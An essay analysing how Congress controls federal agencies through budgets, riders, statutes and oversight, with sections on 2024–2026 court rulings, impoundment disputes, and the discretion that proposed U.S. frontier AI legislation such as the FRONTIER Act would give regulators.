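Researchers can study budget cuts more directly than threats, because agencies keep records of their inspections and enforcement cases. Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, examined how vigorously the EPA enforced clean air law from 1977 to 1985, a period that included the budget cuts of the early 1980s. He used Box-Tiao models, which estimate the normal pattern of a data series and test whether its level shifted after a known event. Wood concluded that elected officials have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and wants to use them, and that such an agency can even move in the opposite direction from its political superiors.

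This sequence comes from Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article that carries a warning not to rely on it, so the details are tentative. Enforcement jumped when Reagan took office and stayed high for several months, even after his appointees had arrived. It fell once the fiscal 1982 budget cuts took effect. After Burford resigned in March 1983, it immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising. The early resistance doesn't show up in yearly totals, which make it look as if the EPA simply obeyed the president.

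Budget cuts seem to explain the fall in enforcement in 1982, but not the recovery. Early in 1983 the administration was still asking for deep cuts. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the administration's 1984 request for four of the EPA's main programmes was about 44 percent below 1981 spending after inflation, and would pay for 29 percent fewer full-time staff. Congress could provide more than the president requested, but that would not explain an immediate rise in March 1983. A change of leadership would explain it, as would the congressional investigations that forced that change. Because both happened at the same time, the enforcement figures cannot separate their effects.

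Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, extended this work to seven agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had a larger effect than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations. This is discouraging for a Congress that wants to restrain a president's agency, because the president chooses agency heads, although the Senate confirms them.

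Enforcement counts can also overstate enforcement, since officials can start a case and later abandon it. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982) examined 43 cases that the EPA had referred to the Justice Department for prosecution and then withdrawn, all of which would still appear in a count of referrals. The EPA said it was reassessing its referrals to streamline the process.

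### Budgets as signals

A budget cut can leave an agency without enough money to do something, or it can persuade officials that Congress and the president want less of it. Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, built a statistical model to separate these two effects. He found that presidents and congressional committees steer agencies mainly through the signals that budget shifts send, rather than by limiting total resources.

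If an agency with 100 inspectors loses three, inspections should fall by about 3 percent if only resources matter. If they fall by 15 percent instead, many of the remaining inspectors have probably concluded that their superiors want less inspection.

Carpenter also found that agencies with more layers of management respond more slowly, which limits what Congress can achieve with a single year's budget. After 1970, executive agencies reacted more strongly to budget signals, which he attributes to reforms that tightened the president's oversight. Budget signals may also explain why EPA enforcement fell in 1982. Congress had approved the cuts that Reagan wanted, so staff could no longer assume that Congress was on their side.

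A budget cut is an imprecise signal, because officials know that someone is displeased but may not know about what. A rider at least specifies the activity Congress objects to, although vague wording can do more damage than Congress intended.

### The clause on gun research

In the early 1990s the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded research on gun injuries. One of the studies found that people in homes with guns were more likely to be murdered there. Gun rights groups accused the agency of campaigning for gun control. In 1996 Congress added a rider, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, that barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million of the CDC injury centre's budget, about what the centre had spent on gun research the year before, to work on brain injuries.

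The rider did not mention research, so scientists could still have counted gun deaths or tested whether locked storage prevented them. But the CDC funded almost no such work for more than twenty years, and Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, in the spending act for 2012.

Officials had good reasons to be more cautious than the rider required. Nobody could say in advance when a finding that guns were dangerous would count as promoting gun control. Officials risked nothing by refusing a grant, but approving one might lose the whole centre its budget. The $2.6 million transfer showed that Congress was willing to take money away.

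Later events suggest that the rider's wording was only part of the problem. In 2012 Dickey called for the research to resume, in a joint article with Mark Rosenberg, who had run the injury centre when the rider passed. President Obama told the CDC in January 2013 to study the causes of gun violence, but Congress refused the money he requested. In 2018 the report language accompanying a spending act stated that the CDC could do this research, but again there was no new money. Regular funding returned only when Congress provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, split between the two health agencies. The rider stayed in the law throughout. Officials had apparently been waiting for Congress to show that it would pay for the research, which the 2018 clarification did not do.

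A longer debate in 1996 might have exposed the difference between advocacy and research, but spending bills seldom allow long debates. The legal scholar Neal Devins argued in the 1980s that the appropriations process prevents Congress from fully considering or explaining the policies it makes through riders, though he accepted that riders are sometimes necessary.

### What general cuts remove

A rider leaves an agency's staff in place, so the agency can resume work when the rider ends. A general budget cut is harder to reverse, because experienced people leave. The Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, reports in *New EPA Enforcement Data Show Decade-Long Decline Sped-Up During Trump Era* that the EPA's inspections, criminal investigations and prosecutions in fiscal 2018 to 2021 were about half their average for 2002 to 2017. It also reports that the EPA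 lost nearly 700 enforcement staff over a decade, or about 22 percent. The group's director, who once ran civil enforcement at the EPA, says the decline began with budget cuts in President Obama's second term.

Enforcement fell more than twice as much as staffing. That would fit Carpenter's argument about signals, but the Trump administration also wanted less enforcement, and the pandemic kept inspectors at home. The slow recovery is better evidence that lost staff are hard to replace. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (2023), another watchdog group, found that in fiscal 2022, under a president who wanted more enforcement, authorised staff time was still below its 2011 peak, by about a quarter for civil enforcement and about a third for monitoring whether companies complied.

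An agency that loses expertise still has to make decisions, and it can get the missing information most easily from the companies it regulates. A regulator with enough engineers to read a company's report, but not to test the product itself, has to trust the company's figures. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had a similar problem when it relied on outside groups to write its safety rules. The EPA figures show that a cut can weaken an agency, but they don't show that it led to capture, because none of them measures this dependence. Still, a Congress that cuts a regulator's budget because it suspects capture may make the problem worse.

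### Too many overseers

At least four committees oversee every federal agency, because each chamber has one that writes the agency's authorizing statutes and another that handles its funding. Many agencies have far more. At one point, 108 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security.

*Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) found that federal executives whose agencies answered to more congressional committees reported more White House influence relative to Congress, even though each extra committee might notice something the others miss. In 2007 and 2008, the researchers surveyed federal executives who ran programmes, and 2,225 people from 128 agencies and bureaus replied, a third of those approached. The survey asked how much influence the White House, congressional committees and other groups had over policy in the respondent's agency.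 The researchers subtracted each person's score for Congress from their score for the White House, which gave a scale from minus 4 (complete control by Congress) to plus 4 (complete control by the White House).

This may be because a president can act alone, while Congress has to agree on a response. A rider or a new law may need the support of several committees with different goals, some of which may be able to block it. Each committee can also leave the work to the others.

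The survey measured influence that leaves no public record, including when officials avoid something because they expect Congress to object. This helps with the identification problem, but the survey relies on officials' own impressions and covers only two years, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president. The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions (2014), in a brief on the research, reports that the result remains after allowing for the complexity of an agency's work and its importance to the president. Those factors could otherwise have explained the result, since they may attract both more committees and more attention from the White House.

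Even when committees pay attention, they may achieve little. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, studied improper payments, such as benefits paid to people who do not qualify, which totalled $247 billion in fiscal 2022. Members of both parties want fewer of them, so a weak result cannot be blamed on disagreement about the goal. When a committee questioned an agency's officials about the problem, the agency's rate of improper payments fell in later years, but only by about a tenth of the yearly improvement that the White House budget office has called a success. Instructions in appropriations committee reports had no consistent effect. Among programmes that had to check their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five laws.

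Ban and Hill measured the effect of an extra hearing, so their result does not rule out that agencies behave better because they know Congress could call one. The legal scholar Brian Feinstein is more optimistic, arguing in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on agencies even though Congress is badly organised to provide it. Hearings may also work better on rules than on payments, because an agency can drop an unpopular rule in a day, whereas better payment systems are slow and expensive to build.

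At least one important committee has been doing less of this work. MacDonald's *Research*, a summary of his publications, describes a study of transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight hearings between 1969 and 2018. From the late 1980s, the committee spent less and less of its time on what officials were doing and more on the policies themselves. It had handled much of the House's environmental legislation in the 1980s, including the 1984 hazardous waste amendments.

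## Do these controls still bind after the legal changes of 2024 to 2026?

When Congress rewrote the environmental statutes in the 1980s, courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress spelled out whatever it did not want the agency to decide. Presidents mostly spent the money Congress appropriated, so members could use the next year's budget as a reward or a threat. The Supreme Court ended the courts' deference to agency readings in 2024, and since 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly refused to spend money Congress provided.

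### Courts and unclear statutes

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned a rule from Burford's EPA. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution, but did not make clear whether a source was a whole factory or each piece of equipment in it. The EPA chose the whole factory, so a company could add a dirty boiler without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, and lower courts turned its opinion into a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency.

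The Supreme Court decided Chevron less than five months before Reagan signed the 1984 waste amendments. Under that decision, a vague word in a statute gave the agency discretion, and Congress could remove that discretion by replacing the word with a number or a date.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay up to about $710 a day for the federal observers on their boats. The statute let the government require observers but did not say who paid for them in this fishery. The Court's six conservative justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may consider the agency's view but do not have to accept it. They still defer to an agency's findings of fact and to reasonable policy choices within its powers.

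Internet regulation shows the difference. Federal law regulates a "telecommunications service" much more strictly than an "information service". Between 2005 and 2019, courts applying Chevron let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classify broadband as an information service, then as a telecommunications service, then as an information service again when control of the commission passed between the parties. In 2024 the FCC tried to return broadband to the stricter category. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2025 because the judges interpreted the law themselves and concluded that broadband was an information service.

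Suppose the reasonable readings of a statute run from 3 to 8 on a scale of strictness. Under Chevron, each president's appointees could move policy anywhere in that range. Now a court picks one reading, say 5, and later appointees must follow it. That limits both bureaucratic and coalitional drift. But if Congress meant 5 and the court picks 3, only a new law can correct the court.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the EPA read this to allow limits that assumed power companies would shift from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court thought the phrase was too vague to support such a large step. It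 also counted against the EPA the fact that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes.

These rulings mostly restrain agencies that want to act, and an agency that wants to do less can use them too. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing partly that Congress had never clearly given it the power to regulate them. In the 1980s, Congress wrote detailed provisions mainly to make a reluctant agency act. The same detail now also protects a willing agency in court because it leaves a judge little to interpret, as with a ban on putting waste with 500 milligrams of lead per litre into landfills.

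Older rules are also easier to challenge now. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Court held that the six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule first harms the company that sues. The decision allowed merchants in North Dakota to challenge the Federal Reserve's 2011 debit card rule a decade after it appeared.

### Clear or detailed?

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress must now write longer and more specific statutes. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued that the Constitution requires Congress to make the important policy decisions itself, but the Court disagreed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It upheld a fund that the FCC makes phone companies pay into, which subsidises service for poor and rural customers. The statute sets no maximum and says only that the money must be "sufficient".

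Justice Elena Kagan wrote for six justices that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC must raise enough to fund the subsidies but no more. She also found that the statute gave enough guidance about who should benefit and which services qualified. The Court therefore kept its lenient test, which requires Congress to give an agency only an "intelligible principle" to follow. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by two colleagues.

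Loper Bright does not require Congress to write detailed statutes either. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Congress can expressly leave a term for an agency to define, or use a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that gives the agency some flexibility. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued soon afterwards that such delegations would restore much of the old deference under another name.

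Justice Kagan, who dissented in Loper Bright, doubted that legislators could foresee the gaps in their own laws. At oral argument, she used artificial intelligence as an example, suggesting that Congress could hardly see a week ahead in that field and would want an agency rather than a court to fill the gaps.

The rulings so far require Congress to be clear about who decides, but not to specify in detail what they should decide. A statute directing an agency to set "appropriate" testing methods is probably safe. Under the major questions doctrine, the same word might not be enough to let the agency take a major product off the market. Congress therefore has to name the strongest powers it wants an agency to have, but it can leave the technical content open. Whether to restrict that content still depends on how much Congress trusts the agency, as it did in 1984.

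### The end of independent commissions

For ninety years Congress could also keep a regulator at some distance from the president by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ruled against this arrangement on 29 June 2026, after President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without such a cause. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the decision. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, and that the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will.

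The ruling dealt only with the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service thinks most of these are now unlikely to survive. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would not have.

In February 2025 Trump increased White House control over independent commissions by ordering them to send their important rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for review, as the EPA has done since 1981. Congress blamed OMB for delaying EPA rules, and the commissions' rules could now be delayed too, although a statutory deadline should still limit the delay.

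The president now controls most independent commissions, which strengthens the power of appointment, the tool that Wood and Waterman found most effective in their study of seven agencies. This control may also affect riders. MacDonald found that Congress seldom dropped riders on independent commissions, but Congress now has less reason to keep them.

Congress still has some options, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can take powers back from a commission, although Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto such a bill. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission acts.

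If a five-member commission needs four votes to issue a rule and can have no more than three members from one party, at least one member from outside the president's party has to agree to each rule. But the president can now dismiss the two members from outside the party and leave their seats empty, and the remaining three cannot issue a rule. The voting requirement keeps the president's appointees from overreaching, but it also gives the president an easy way to block new rules. Similarly, the National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members.

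### Refusing to spend

Impoundment is when a president refuses to spend, or delays spending, money that Congress has appropriated. After President Nixon withheld billions of dollars, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. It lets the president ask Congress to rescind, or cancel, an appropriation. The president can withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request, but must release it if Congress does not pass a rescission bill by then.

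In July 2025 Republicans in Congress used a rescission bill under the 1974 act to cancel $9 billion. This was legal, but it damaged the bargaining behind spending bills. A rescission bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while the original spending usually needs 60 votes. The majority can therefore cancel a programme a few months after senators in the minority voted for a spending bill in return for it.

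The administration went further that August, when it asked Congress to cancel about $5 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September. GAO's *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* describes this tactic as a request made so late that the money expires before anyone can use it. The administration did it again on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, for about $810 million in health, education, housing and other funds. The House had already gone home, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. Even if both chambers had met without a break, the 45-day review period would have run into November.

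The administration argues that the act lets it hold the money for 45 days even if the money expires in that time. GAO rejected this argument in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), four days after the request. It concluded that the act permits only a temporary delay, and that the president must release the money in time for agencies to use it unless Congress cancels it.

GAO had also found violations in cases where the administration made no request to Congress. At the Institute of Museum and Library Services, for example, the administration cancelled thousands of grants and cut spending to about 19 percent of what Congress had provided. Russell Vought, who runs OMB, has told agencies to disregard GAO's conclusions, and GAO cannot order anyone to spend money.

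Courts have given a less definite answer. Aid organisations sued over the foreign aid money. SCOTUSblog reported in August 2025 that an appeals judge thought they might have a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. A district judge then ordered the administration to commit the money, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on 26 September in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025). The Court thought the 1974 act probably prevented private groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce an appropriation, but called this a "preliminary view". Kagan dissented and wanted the lower courts to consider such a weighty question first (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*).

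Public Citizen (2025), whose lawyers represented some of the aid organisations, warned that presidents would probably be free to ignore future appropriations laws unless Congress acted. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, another critic of the administration, notes that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on its merits. Both points are fair. The law is unsettled, but a president who only needs to delay until 30 September can avoid spending the money without a final ruling.

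The 2026 request produced lawsuits within days. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports suits by a coalition of states, recipients of education grants and a group of housing organisations. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) shows how much such a rescission can take from a small programme. Congress had appropriated $57.5 million for housing counselling, and the administration tried to cancel $56.1 million of it.

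Hood-Nuño (2026) reports in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* that the judge in that case, Jia Cobb, suspended the 30 September deadline for the housing money. Cobb did not decide whether the rescission was legal, but the order stopped the money from expiring, which removes the main advantage of a late request. If other courts do the same, and higher courts let them, pocket rescissions will be much less useful to a president.

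### Safeguards in the spending bills

Congress responded cautiously in its fiscal 2026 spending acts, which it finished passing in early February, except for homeland security. The acts were more specific than usual about how much each programme should get. Democrats had proposed broader safeguards in 2025 but failed to win Republican support, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Include Robust Government-wide Guardrails in 2027 Appropriations*. The acts did not forbid pocket rescissions, and seven months later the administration made one. Senate Democrats tried to block it and failed, according to Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*.

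The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities also blames weak wording. Congress had made clear that it did not want the Agriculture Department to relocate staff without approval, but the department began moving many of them anyway. The think tank wants Congress to use outright prohibitions that a court could enforce.

The fiscal 2027 bills are only a partial answer. The Senate's appropriations chair held them back until after the November elections, as Roll Call's *Winter funding fight brewing* had predicted. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, compares how the two chambers treat research agencies. For the National Science Foundation, the president requested $3.96 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate bill provides about $8.83 billion. The Senate also added reporting duties and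 a demand that agencies announce grant competitions on time, while the House left more to agency discretion.

Many of the Senate's instructions are only report language. In one, the Senate complains that the administration had not complied with earlier limits on cuts to the National Science Foundation's divisions. If the administration ignored those limits, a second instruction may not achieve much more.

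None of this is law yet. On 1 September 2026 the House cleared a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). By 30 November Congress had not finished the twelve annual funding bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Without another bill, the government would face its third funding lapse of the year. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, expected a second stopgap into February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. A stopgap normally carries forward the previous year's conditions, so the 2026 safeguards would continue and the new ones would not yet take effect.

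### When officials stop fearing the next bill

The legal scholar Samuel Bagenstos, who was OMB's general counsel under President Biden, argued in July 2026 that the law of federal spending depended on fear of the next spending bill. Congress often gave agencies large sums with few binding conditions, and courts rarely intervened. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because the money came from a general appropriation that did not mention the programme.

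According to Bagenstos, such loose arrangements worked because the appropriations committees could punish an agency within a year. Agencies therefore followed report language and kept lawyers and budget officers who knew what the committees expected. They also asked the committees for permission before moving money between programmes, even after *Chadha* made it unconstitutional for a committee to veto such a move, because they did not want to anger the people who wrote their budgets.

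Bagenstos thinks this fear has almost gone. The administration withheld large sums and took down a public database of OMB's spending decisions, which it restored only after a court order. Congress did not respond by cutting anything the president valued. Senate Democrats had some leverage but ended the long shutdown of late 2025 without winning any new protection for Congress's control of spending.

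If Bagenstos is right, report language becomes little more than advice, and a general appropriation lets the president choose which programmes to keep. Congress would have to put amounts and dates into the law and attach automatic consequences. He suggests, for instance, that Congress could hold back money for immigration detention until the administration has committed the money for medical research. It could also release a programme's funds in quarterly instalments, so that OMB would have no say in the timing. He would also abolish the special rescission procedure.

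He expects less from the courts because judges look for a definite violation, and many spending disputes do not involve one. If an administration dismisses much of an agency's staff, for example, nobody can say whether the agency became unable to spend its appropriation after losing a tenth, a quarter or half of them.

His evidence comes mostly from 2025 and early 2026, when one party held the presidency and both chambers. MacDonald counted riders and found that Congress uses more of them when its majority distrusts the president, so a Congress hostile to the president might punish conduct that this one tolerated. The threat of a budget cut also works only on officials who want the money. It could not deter Vought, who wanted a smaller Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but it might still restrain a regulator that hopes to grow.

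### Bans, commands and who can sue

A ban on spending has held up better than a command to spend, partly because of the Antideficiency Act. The act punishes officials who violate a spending ban, but it also forbids agencies to spend money before OMB has released it. If Congress orders an agency to spend $10 million and OMB releases nothing, an official who spends the money anyway breaks the law, which helps the president block the spending.

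In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would pay no more than 15 percent on top of each research grant for overheads such as buildings and administration. Since 2018 a rider had forbidden it to spend money on changing how it set these payments. States, universities and medical organisations sued, and a district court blocked the cap. An appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026, relying partly on the rider. Congress had also told NIH how much to spend on research, but the administration still cancelled more than 1,800 NIH grants, which GAO found to be an illegal impoundment.

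Bans can still fail, especially if Congress only refuses to fund an activity instead of forbidding it. In 2019 Trump asked for $5.7 billion for a border wall and Congress provided $1.375 billion. Trump then declared an emergency and took billions more from other accounts, mostly military ones. GAO found the transfers it reviewed lawful, and the lawsuits ended without a final ruling when Biden stopped the project. A rider that covered money from "this or any other act" would have been harder to avoid. The threat of prosecution is also weak while the president approves of the violation, because the prosecutors work for the president.

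The table compares who can take the government to court.

| What the government ignores | Who can probably sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on money for a new rule | A company the rule regulates | Little, because the rule harms the company directly and a court can cancel it |
| A ban on money for weakening a rule | People the old rule protected | They must show that the change harms them in particular |
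| A command to pay grants | The intended recipients | The Supreme Court's 2025 order, and separate rulings that send many cancelled grants to a court that can award money only later |
| A command to fund a regulator's own work | Perhaps only the head of GAO | GAO has sued once, in 1975, and courts may now doubt its right to do so |
| A deadline for a rule | People the rule would protect | A court can order the rule but cannot provide the staff to write it |

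A regulator is more exposed to impoundment than a grant programme. When a president withholds housing grants, dozens of organisations lose money and can sue. If a president withheld the money an AI regulator needed to test models, no outside organisation would lose a payment. The withholding would instead put members of the public at greater risk from dangerous products, and courts seldom let people sue over such a general risk.

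The tools that have weakened most are those Congress would use to keep an agency working: spending floors, report language and commissions whose members the president cannot dismiss. Limitation riders remain strong. Courts can still enforce statutory deadlines, although a president can now deprive the agency of the staff it needs to meet them.

Lipton argues that a hammer discourages industry lawsuits, an argument that matters more now that courts no longer defer to agencies. A hammer also takes effect without funding, but someone still has to enforce the default. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok from American app stores on 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The owner did not sell, the Supreme Court upheld the law, and the ban took effect. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and TikTok kept operating for a year until a sale went through.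 App stores faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, but only the attorney general could impose them, and the attorney general had promised in writing not to. If the law had also let private parties sue, the president's order alone would not have protected the companies.

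## How much discretion would the proposed AI regulators have?

No U.S. federal agency can yet write binding safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The closest to a regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests new models. In 2026, members of Congress proposed giving regulatory powers to CAISI or a new office. Their main bill, the FRONTIER Act, requires officials to write rules within six months but leaves them wide discretion over what the rules contain and includes no penalty if they write none.

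### What CAISI can do now

CAISI tests models that developers agree to share with it, and works on voluntary standards. It cannot make a company submit a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. It has no authorizing statute of its own, so it has no statutory mandate to drift from. It also doesn't fit any of Shapiro and Glicksman's four types, because even a discretionary statute gives an agency the power to make rules.

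Congress can control CAISI through its funding, but the current appropriation is only $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*. Collins's *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026) reports that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, with no public explanation. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Without a statute requiring CAISI to publish its results, members of Congress can complain or change its budget, but they cannot point to a broken legal duty.

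On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. One of its aims is to give the government access to major new models before their public release, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Developers can refuse to give it. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the order explicitly rules out requiring developers to get a licence before release.

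The order's compulsory instructions are for federal agencies. For example, it tells the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on defending the government's civilian computer systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. A later president could cancel the order without asking Congress.

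The government can sometimes restrict a model under laws written for other purposes. Mills reports that in June the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. According to Mills, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

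The House Science Committee approved a bill on 25 June that would put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would give the Commerce Department 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", keeping the initials CAISI (House Science Committee, 2026). A later administration could not abolish a statutory office on its own, but it could leave it understaffed. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committees but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

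### From the June draft to the July bill

Two broader proposals would regulate developers directly. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in June, would have put CAISI in charge. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says CAISI would still write voluntary standards but would also license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess large developers. The draft gave the Commerce Secretary discretion to set minimum standards by rule, so the secretary could have decided never to set any.

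Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They kept the licensed auditors but gave the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They also made the optional rules compulsory, with deadlines, and added a power to suspend dangerous models.

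The July bill omits the draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially, but that an employee who did so could lose their job. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. That is true of ordinary violations, such as a company ignoring its own safety plan, because the bill's reporting channel covers only incidents and catastrophic risks.

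The bill applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure officials could raise. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which over the past three years have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed auditor.

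These numbers leave officials little room to decide whom to regulate. A July 2026 bill from U.S. Senator Mark Warner would instead cover any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Someone would have to judge whether each model meets that definition, which involves much more discretion.

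The table sorts the main provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) into the four types.

| Type | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Ministerial: Congress decides whether and how | Large developers must register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow it. All frontier developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| Coercive: Congress decides whether, officials decide how | Within 180 days, officials must issue rules on what frameworks must contain, on licensing IVOs, and on which changes to a model or framework count as major. |
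| Prescriptive: officials decide whether, Congress limits how | Officials may license an IVO or suspend a model only after making findings that the bill specifies. |
| Discretionary: officials decide both | Officials may write rules on the format of reports, and may order extra assessments of very large developers. |

### Duties that need no rule

A year after the bill became law, every large developer would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to develop.

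The framework would have to cover nine subjects, including how the company decides whether to release a model and how it protects the weights from theft. This duty would apply even if the Under Secretary wrote no rules. The federal attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

These provisions are ministerial in form, like the 1984 ban on liquid waste in landfills, but much less definite because each company chooses its own danger thresholds. Suppose one company withholds any model that gives an amateur noticeable help with a biological weapon, while another withholds only a model that could guide an amateur to a finished weapon. Both comply if they follow their own frameworks. The four types divide discretion between Congress and the agency, but here the companies hold most of it until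 the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements.

Other direct duties still depend on officials. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, using a channel that the Under Secretary has to create. Without that channel, the developer has nowhere to send the report, though it would still have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

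Read literally, the registration clause even contains a hammer, a consequence that takes effect if the regulator fails to act. After the first year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement, in a form the Under Secretary prescribes, and paid a fee. If there were no form and no fee, nobody could comply. But the sponsors probably did not intend this as a threat, and a court would probably excuse the companies. The penalty is also only $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

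### Rules due in 180 days

The bill gives the Under Secretary six months to issue three sets of rules, each with public notice and comment, but it provides very little for the office that would write them. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the office exists only because of one line in the bill's definitions. Under that line, the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so the Senate would not vote on the appointment.

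The record of environmental deadlines suggests the rules would be late. The EPA missed most of its deadlines even though it had experienced staff for many of its rules, and the new Under Secretary would have to hire staff while writing the rules.

Nothing in the bill takes effect if the Under Secretary misses the 180 days. It also has no clause that lets members of the public sue over the delay, so they would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act and show that the delay harmed them in particular. The consequences would differ from rule to rule:

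- Without minimum requirements, companies' own frameworks would stand.
- Without criteria for major changes, a developer would decide for itself whether a modified model needs a new public report.
- Without licensing rules, no IVO could get a licence, and the assessments would never begin.

The missing licensing rules would matter most, because a very large developer has to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. If the Under Secretary licenses nobody, very large developers never have to hire one.

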